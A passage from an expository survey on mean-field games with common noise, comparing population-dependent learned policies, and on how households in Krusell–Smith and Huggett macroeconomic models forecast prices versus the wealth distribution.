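The beach-bar game is a serious test of whether the population distribution μ can replace the shock history. At each of its 50 steps, a shock may move everyone at a given position together by up to five places in either direction, independently of the other positions. μ consists of just 20 numbers, the share of the population at each position. A table of shock histories is impossible because a single step has 11²⁰ possible shocks, or nearly 7 × 10²⁰.

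Lambrecht and Laurière find that the population-dependent learner does better across the settings of all three games. It learns how experts respond to the crowd, while the population-independent learner reproduces only their average behaviour. For example, when players are at the bar at step 10, the actions of the expert and the population-dependent learner depend on whether the crowd is at the bar, just below it or just above it. The population-independent learner acts the same way in all three cases.

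In the two-location game, a population-dependent policy cannot have a real advantage in exploitability when η = 0, because the common shock has no effect, or when η = 1, because the players' choices have no effect. The evidence therefore comes from the 15 combinations with η between 0 and 1.

In the night-club game, the population-dependent learner imitates the experts better, but its advantage in reward among experts is less clear. The game lasts 30 steps, and each shock displaces players at only two of the 20 positions. At the beach bar with η = 0.3, shocks hit about a quarter of the positions at each step. A population-independent policy may therefore miss less by ignoring the population in the night-club game. As the coin-tossing example shows, a lone learner can also do well among experts without responding to the population.

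The bounds on exploitability don't strictly apply to the two larger games, because they assume that rewards change gradually with μ. In these games, rewards jump as soon as more than 10% of the population is at the bar or in one club, and players then lose interest in the bar or turn to the other club.

The comparison may also exaggerate what a population would lose if nobody could see μ. The population-independent learner copies the average action of experts who do see it, which is usually not the equilibrium among players who don't. In the one-move game solved by hand, copying the experts' average action gives −x/4. If everyone did this, a player who could see the population would gain 0.078 by deviating, compared with 0.056 in the equilibrium among players who see only their own position. The experiments show that a learner should use μ when it imitates players who use it, but they don't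 measure how well a population could do by adapting to not seeing μ.

### Remembering a public signal

Real players rarely observe the whole population. For example, an investor sees share prices, and a citizen during an epidemic hears how many people are infected. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, by Clarisse Wibault and colleagues, studies players who all receive the same partial signal. A recurrent network keeps track of past signals in a fixed-size memory, which it updates whenever a new signal arrives. Each player's action depends on this memory and the player's own current state.

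Because the signals are public, everyone has the same memory. If players also remembered their private histories, two players in the same state could behave differently, and a simulation would have to follow a separate group for every possible history. Wibault and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a player's private history adds no information about the population or the shock beyond what the public signals and the player's current state provide.

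They give a counterexample themselves. Half the players are at each of two locations, and a hidden common coin toss decides whether everybody stays put or everybody switches. The population distribution μ is the same in both cases, so the toss can't be inferred from it, but a player who remembers its previous location knows the result. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1, this memory raises the expected reward from 1/2 to 1.

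The training method draws the common shocks at random but calculates the effects of individual luck exactly. If a player has a 10% chance of slipping, for example, the method gives the slip a weight of 0.1 instead of simulating many players and counting how many slip. It then adjusts the policy to raise a player's expected reward while treating the population's path as given, which makes it a method for games. If the adjustment included the policy's effect on the population, the method would look for the best joint plan, as in cooperative control.

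Wibault and colleagues test the method with ten random seeds in each of three games. Measured in actual computing time, it converges about ten times faster than model-free methods, which learn only from simulated experience. But unlike those methods, it has to know how each player's state responds to the player's actions and to the shocks.

In the beach-bar game, the bar may close halfway through the 30 steps, with probability 1/2. A player right next to the bar when it closes loses 100 points, while a player standing one place further away when it is open loses only one extra point per step. Players therefore do better if they step back just before the possible closing time and return if the bar stays open. Only players with memory learned to do this, both with the new method and with a slower model-free method that also used a recurrent network.

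This is weaker evidence for remembering shocks than it may seem, because the players don't observe the time. They observe the average position, the location of the bar and whether it is open. Players with memory can learn to count the steps, but those without it cannot tell when the possible closing time is near. Players following an ordinary population-independent policy, which takes the time as an input, could also leave before the closing time. However, they could not respond correctly afterwards, because the correct response depends on whether the bar has closed.

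Wibault and colleagues also use a linear-quadratic game with the same back-and-forth current as Wu and colleagues. Players see only the population's average, so memory helps them work out which way the current will push next. In an economic game where households see only prices, the version without memory reached a similar exploitability to the version with memory. The new method had the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in all three games. The mirror-descent method it was compared with had no memory, so the results don't show that the new method would beat Wu and colleagues' version, which receives μ and the shock history.

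### Small games and approximate best responses

All these tests of population-dependent policies use small state spaces. Lambrecht and Laurière's largest games have 20 positions, and most of those in Wu and colleagues' paper have between 11 and 121. Wibault and colleagues go up to 1,000 states, but their policies receive one to three public numbers instead of the whole distribution. Perolat and colleagues solved games with hundreds of billions of states, but with policies that do not use μ. Even on small grids, Wu and colleagues needed a larger network to handle more variety in the population. When they trained on 30 starting distributions instead of five, a network with 64 units per layer struggled to converge, so they used 256.

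The researchers also chose the shocks. A network trained and tested on shocks from the same known distribution has an advantage that a real player would lack. Larger and more frequent shocks can make observing the population more important, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the shocks the researchers picked. Lambrecht and Laurière handle this better than the others by varying both the strength and the type of shock. They have not yet applied their method to data from a real population.

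Measuring exploitability is another weak point, because it requires the best possible deviation. A program that finds only a fairly good deviation underestimates exploitability and makes a policy look closer to equilibrium than it is. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate exact best responses in their tests with 30 starting distributions, and mirror descent with μ still does better than fictitious play with μ. Wibault and colleagues compare their policies with a deviator who has perfect information. This avoids the underestimate, but the result can be above zero even if no player could do better with the public signal alone.

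No convergence theorem covers the newest methods as implemented. The proofs for fictitious play and mirror descent concern idealised updates and monotone games. Meynard's theorem does not require monotonicity, but it assumes exact best responses and that the game has a potential. Neural networks introduce errors in every round, and players in the night-club and linear-quadratic games prefer to be near each other, which can create several equilibria. Wibault and colleagues observed stable convergence in all their experiments, but they note that different runs may reach different equilibria. Low exploitability does not indicate which of these equilibria a real population would reach.

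## Macroeconomic models: how much of the population a household must track

Researchers invented most of the games in those experiments to test their algorithms. Macroeconomists have their own mean-field game, in which the players are households and the common noise is the business cycle. Macroeconomists have studied how much of the population a household needs to track for more than 25 years.

The standard version comes from Krusell and Smith (1998), in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*. A household has wealth a and earning power y, which rises and falls with its own luck. It chooses how much to consume, c, and carries the rest into the next period as wealth a′:

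c + a′ = (1 + r)a + wy.

It cannot insure itself against losing its job, and it cannot borrow beyond a fixed limit. It maximises the expected utility of its consumption over time, with later periods counting for less. The interest rate r and the wage w depend on the total capital K, which is the average wealth of all households, and on productivity Z:

r = αZK^(α−1) − δ and w = (1 − α)ZK^α,

where α is capital's share of income and δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

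In the notation of mean-field games, a household's state X is the pair (a, y), the individual noise W moves y, the common noise B moves Z, and μ is the joint distribution of wealth and earning power. Households affect one another only through the interest rate r and the wage w. With α = 0.36, δ = 0.08, Z = 1 and K = 5, r is 4.85% and w is 1.14. Raising K by 1% lowers r by about 0.08 percentage points.

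### Why today's prices cannot forecast tomorrow's

A household's budget in this model contains r and w, which depend on μ only through the average K. The distribution of capital matters to the household only because it affects how much the population will save, and therefore what K will be next year.

Suppose that Z stays at 1 and that a household with wealth a carries 0.95a + 0.25 into the next year, except that a household with no wealth spends everything it earns. If every household owns 5, capital stays at 5. If half the households own 10 and the other half own nothing, capital falls to 4.875. Both economies have the same wage and an interest rate of 4.85% this year. Next year the interest rate is still 4.85% in the first economy but 5.06% in the second. A household that knows only this year's prices cannot tell which interest rate to expect next year.

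A process has the Markov property if its present value contains everything about its past that helps to predict its future. The distribution and productivity together have this property, but prices alone do not. Moll (2024) argues in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* that this is why a household with rational expectations must forecast the whole distribution to forecast two prices. The distribution then becomes an argument of the household's value function, as in the master equation.

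The household also needs to know how everyone else will save, since those saving decisions produce next year's distribution. Moll describes a computer version in which the distribution is a histogram with 100,000 cells. The table of probabilities for moving between cells then has ten billion entries.

### Forecasting with one number

Krusell and Smith replaced the distribution with its mean. Their households know K and Z, and they forecast next period's capital with a simple rule. The algorithm finds a rule that is consistent with the behaviour it produces:

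1. Guess the numbers g and h in the rule ln K′ = g + h ln K, with a separate pair for each level of productivity.
2. Solve the problem of a household that believes the rule. Its plan depends on only four numbers (a, y, K and Z), so standard methods work.
3. Simulate a large population that follows this plan through a long random sequence of productivity shocks, and record K in every period.
4. Fit g and h to the recorded values by least squares.
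5. If the fitted numbers differ from the guess, adjust the guess and return to the second step.

Once the simulation yields the same rule that households assumed, the modeller checks how well the rule fits. If the fit is poor, the modeller can have households track a second statistic, such as the variance of wealth, and repeat the procedure. The simulation in the third step follows the full distribution, but households use only the statistics they track.

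The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in ln K that the rule explains. *Accuracy of models with heterogeneous agents* (Den Haan, 2010) examines a Krusell–Smith economy in which R² is 0.999997. Since ln K has a standard deviation of about 2.5%, the rule typically misses next period's capital by about 0.004%. In the economy with K = 5, an error of that size would put the interest rate off by 0.0003 percentage points, while a 3% productivity shock would move it by 0.39 points. A household that tracks only the mean of the distribution therefore adds about a thousandth to the uncertainty it already faces.

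Tracking the mean works so well because saving is almost linear in wealth. If every household saved the same fraction of an extra dollar, moving a dollar from one household to another would leave total saving unchanged, and only K would matter. In the earlier example, the half of the population without wealth did not fit this pattern. In the Krusell–Smith model, most households build up enough wealth to get through a spell of bad luck, so their saving is close to linear. Households near the borrowing limit behave differently, but they own very little of the capital.

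A household can therefore ignore some differences in how other households save. Suppose a recession moves 1% of all wealth from households that keep 95 cents of an extra dollar to households that keep 85 cents. Next year's capital is then 0.1% lower than it would have been, which raises the interest rate by 0.008 percentage points.

### A near-perfect fit can still be wrong

In *Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion*, Den Haan (2010) argues that R² has "fatal flaws" as a test of such rules. In one experiment, he starts from the fitted rule, lowers h, and adjusts g so that the errors still average zero.

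| Value of h | R² | Standard deviation of ln K implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (fitted) | 0.999997 | 2.48% |
| 0.954 | 0.9999 | 2.17% |
| 0.932 | 0.999 | 1.74% |
| 0.864 | 0.99 | 1.13% |

The rule in the last row removes more than half of the fluctuations in capital, even though its R² of 0.99 would normally indicate a very good fit.

R² misses this because it evaluates one-period-ahead forecasts that each start from the true value of K, so errors never accumulate. With h = 0.96, the same error repeated every period eventually accumulates to 25 times its original size. Den Haan instead proposes giving the rule only the starting value and the sequence of productivity shocks, running it without correction, and measuring the largest gap between its path and the true one.

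In an artificial example, next period's capital depends on its last two values, but the forecasting rule uses only the latest. In every simulated sample, R² was at least 0.994, but the largest gap between forecast and actual capital was at least 3.3%, which is more than the standard deviation of the capital series.

The Krusell–Smith rule passes the harder test, with a largest gap of 0.114% of capital, or about 0.01 percentage points in the interest rate. Krusell and Smith also checked forecasts 100 periods ahead, which Den Haan considers an equally powerful test. The criticism therefore applies mainly to later work that reports only R².

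### Economies in which the mean is not enough

Economists call the near-sufficiency of the mean "approximate aggregation". It is a numerical finding about particular models, and it can fail.

Tracking only average wealth fails most clearly in an economy based on a model by Mark Huggett, in which households save only by lending to one another. One household's asset is another's debt, so average wealth is always zero and can't help predict the future. The interest rate still changes because it must balance desired lending and borrowing, which depend on how wealth is distributed across households.

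The Huggett model has been hard to solve with aggregate shocks. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* that the organisers of a journal's 2010 special issue on solution methods asked every team to solve both the Krusell–Smith model and the Huggett model with aggregate risk. No team solved the Huggett model, and the organisers dropped it.

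Tracking only the mean can also fail in models with capital. Winberry (2018), in *A method for solving and estimating heterogeneous agent macro models*, finds that approximate aggregation breaks down when shocks to the productivity of new investment are volatile enough. Reiter (2009), in *Approximate and Almost-Exact Aggregation in Dynamic Stochastic Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, warns that one cannot expect approximate aggregation in all models, and that even versions of the Krusell–Smith economy can need more variables.

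Winberry (2016) points out that a method that relies on approximate aggregation limits by construction how the distribution can affect the economy. Testing whether the distribution matters therefore requires a method that doesn't impose this limit, because otherwise the test is circular.

### Is it plausible that households forecast distributions?

In the full rational-expectations solution, someone who wants a mortgage predicts future interest rates by first predicting how assets will be distributed across the whole economy. Specialists with powerful computers struggle with this problem, and Moll thinks it implausible that ordinary households solve it. Moll also finds the Krusell–Smith rule hard to believe, and knows of no evidence that people forecast average wealth to predict interest rates.

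The computational burden also limits what economists can study. Many avoid it by treating a shock as a single surprise, after which everyone knows the future path of prices, or by linearising the model with respect to aggregate shocks. Both approaches resemble the small-noise strategy of Ahuja, Ren and Yang, in which players plan as if no more shocks were coming. Neither approach is suitable for financial crises, where large shocks have effects out of proportion to their size.

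Moll proposes that households in these models forecast prices directly, and gives three criteria for how they should do it.

The first requirement is that the household's problem must become easier to compute. This excludes several well-known behavioural theories. In cognitive discounting, for example, people shrink the rational forecast towards a default value, but they need the rational forecast to do so, so their problem is no easier.

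The second criterion is consistency with the evidence, much of it from surveys, on what people expect. People hold very different beliefs about the same economy, whereas under rational expectations they would all hold the same one. Individual forecasts tend to overreact to news that concerns only the forecaster, while the average forecast underreacts to news about the economy. People who are denied credit become more pessimistic about inflation, unemployment and share prices.

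The third criterion is that beliefs must respond to the economy in the model. They should become roughly accurate in a stable environment and change when policy changes. Otherwise the model is subject to the "Lucas critique", Robert Lucas's argument that a forecasting habit estimated under one policy predicts behaviour poorly under another.

Moll acknowledges that the survey evidence is weaker than it looks. People who are unsure tend to give probabilities close to 50%, so they appear to expect high inflation when a survey asks how likely inflation is to exceed 10%, and low inflation when it asks how likely inflation is to exceed zero. Some of the measured disagreement is therefore noise. The surveys also measure what people believe, and beliefs that differ from the rational forecast matter for the economy only if they lead to different choices.

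### Why keep the rational benchmark?

Economists adopted rational expectations to repair a specific defect. John Muth's model from 1961 shows it well. Suppliers decide how much to produce one period ahead, based on the price they expect. If p is the price relative to its long-run average, p^e is the expected value and u is a random supply shock, the market clears at

p = −(γ/β)p^e − u/β,

where γ and β measure how strongly supply and demand respond to the price. Let γ/β = 0.8, and suppose that suppliers always expect the last price to continue. After a price of 10 they produce too much, and the next price is −8 on average. They were expecting 10. The same kind of mistake recurs every period, and anyone who noticed could profit from it. Lucas and Edward Prescott described such errors as "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible". If the shocks are independent over time, the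 rational forecast is simply zero, and on average it is right.

Rational expectations also prevent a modeller from choosing beliefs to produce a desired result, because expectations follow from the preferences, technology and shocks specified in the model. Thomas Sargent, who helped develop the approach, has called the alternative a "wilderness", since beliefs can be wrong in endlessly many ways.

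People may arrive at rational forecasts without calculating them, which partly answers the charge of implausibility. If Muth's suppliers forecast with the average of all past prices, their forecast converges to the rational one, and economists have proved similar results for more general models. But these results need strong assumptions, and convergence can be slow. A household that never looks at the distribution also cannot learn the exact rational forecast when that forecast depends on the distribution.

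Modellers who reject rational expectations as a description of people still need them as a benchmark, because without the rational solution it is hard to say how much worse off a household is when it uses a simpler rule.

### Households that watch prices

Yang and colleagues, including Moll, apply the idea of forecasting prices directly. They restrict in two stages what a household can see.

In the first stage, a household observes all past and present prices but not the distribution. Under standard conditions, this does not limit the household, because the complete history of prices contains all the information useful for forecasting them, much as a complete record of shocks can replace the population distribution in a noise-dependent policy. The real restriction comes in the second stage, where a household's decision may depend only on its own state, current productivity and current prices.

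In the resulting restricted perceptions equilibrium, all households use the same rule, that rule generates the prices, and no household could raise its expected utility at those prices by switching to another rule with the same inputs. The equilibrium of the one-move game among players who saw only their own position was also of this type. As in that game, a household that could also see the distribution might do better than the others.

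To find the equilibrium, Yang and colleagues store the rule as a table. In the Huggett model it covers 200 levels of wealth, 3 of individual income, 30 of aggregate income and 20 interest rates, or 360,000 combinations. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Simulate 512 random histories of the aggregate shock, each 170 years long, with all households following the current table.
2. Calculate the average lifetime utility of a household over these histories.
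3. Change the table slightly in the direction that raises this utility, while holding the paths of prices fixed, because no single household can move them.

The households learn which choices work well on average at each combination of prices and circumstances, without estimating a forecasting rule. Only the common shocks are random draws, as in the method of Wibault and colleagues. Yang and colleagues call this approach structural reinforcement learning, because households learn about prices by trial and error but already know how their own income and savings work.

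Conditioning on prices also makes it easier to find the interest rate that clears the market. The table lists how much each household would save at each interest rate, so summing over the population gives total saving at each rate. If households as a group want to borrow 0.02 at 3% and lend 0.01 at 3.5%, the market-clearing rate is 3.33% by interpolation. Most other methods need a separate search for this rate in every simulated period.

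On a single graphics processor, the algorithm took an average of 57 seconds for the Krusell–Smith model and 75 seconds for the Huggett model with aggregate risk. It took 200 seconds for a New Keynesian model, in which firms can change their prices only at a cost, so they have to consider future inflation. The Krusell–Smith time is similar to those of other methods. The Huggett time is more impressive, given that model's history.

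### How much do current prices leave out?

Yang and colleagues report three checks on whether the restriction changes the answer, each covering a different part of the problem.

In the first test, the interest rate follows a given Markov process that households do not affect. A standard method can solve this problem reliably, and its solution is almost indistinguishable from the algorithm's. This shows that the algorithm finds good decisions, but not that current prices are enough for a household to track in general, because the Markov assumption guarantees that they are enough here.

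For the Krusell–Smith model, they compare their solution with DeepHAM's, which uses neural networks to approximate rational behaviour with the distribution as an input. When both economies start from the same distribution and face the same shocks, the paths of total consumption and capital are nearly identical.

This is good evidence for the Krusell–Smith model, but a less demanding test of prices than it may seem. Dividing the wage by the gross return on capital gives

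w/(r + δ) = K(1 − α)/α,

so a household that sees both prices can work out K exactly, and then Z. It has the same information as a household in Krusell and Smith's own algorithm, and the mean was already known to be nearly sufficient there.

Yang and colleagues also find that total consumption in this model can range from about 1.24 to 1.6 at nearly the same productivity, and they take this as a sign that the distribution matters. But much of that range could come from differences in total capital, which households can infer from current prices.

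The third check uses the Huggett model, where households can infer much less from the single price. Yang and colleagues add the previous period's interest rate to the household's information and solve the model again. With income, productivity and the current interest rate held fixed, consumption hardly changes with the earlier rate. However, one earlier price is only a small part of the full history, and there was no rational solution of this model to compare with. Wibault and colleagues also found that a memory of past prices made little difference in their economic game.

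A more direct check would be to let one household observe the distribution while all the others watch prices, and calculate how much it gains. Yang and colleagues do not report this gain, which is the exploitability of the price-based rule.

These computations do not contradict the theorems. The best policy in a game with common noise generally depends on μ, and the example with two economies shows why this is true of saving. The main theorems on the master equation do not cover the Krusell–Smith model, because they assume players move around a circle, where they never reach a borrowing limit. But the solvable games suggest how to reconcile the theory with the computations. In those games, a player's loss from ignoring the population depended on how much its own information left uncertain, and in the Krusell–Smith model current prices leave very little uncertain.

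The gap could be much wider in a crisis. Two economies might have the same interest rate today, but with 5% of households near their borrowing limit in one and 30% in the other. A deep recession would force many more households in the second to cut their spending, which might be hard to predict from current prices. Yang and colleagues see financial crises as a promising application but have not yet solved a model of one.

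Crises would also test the learning method on rare situations, where it is weakest. In the existing experiments, repeated runs agree closely about common situations but less closely about rare ones, such as very high wealth, because the simulated households seldom experience them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns more generally that these algorithms can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something is wrong.

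### From model households to real ones

The households in these models are good at using prices because the algorithm gives them a great deal of practice. In the Huggett model it needed about 480 rounds, or some 42 million simulated years. Yang and colleagues say they do not intend this as a realistic account of human learning. By Moll's criteria, their approach is tractable and households' beliefs respond to the economy, but it does not fit the evidence on expectations, which shows, for example, that people give extra weight to events they have lived through.

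Economists calibrate a model by choosing numbers such as the capital share or the persistence of income so that it resembles an actual economy, but how households form expectations remains an assumption. The models are also much simpler than actual economies. A real household faces house prices, rents, lending standards and uncertain chances of finding a job, and it may not follow even the interest rate closely.

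The two solutions of the Krusell–Smith model match closely, which makes the question harder to settle with ordinary economic data. If households that track the whole distribution produce the same path of consumption and capital as households that look only at current prices, data on consumption and capital cannot show which kind an economy contains. That would require data on what individual households expect and how they act on those expectations. Moll suggests surveys that ask people what they would expect in a recession or under a different policy, since their beliefs about an ordinary year reveal little about either.
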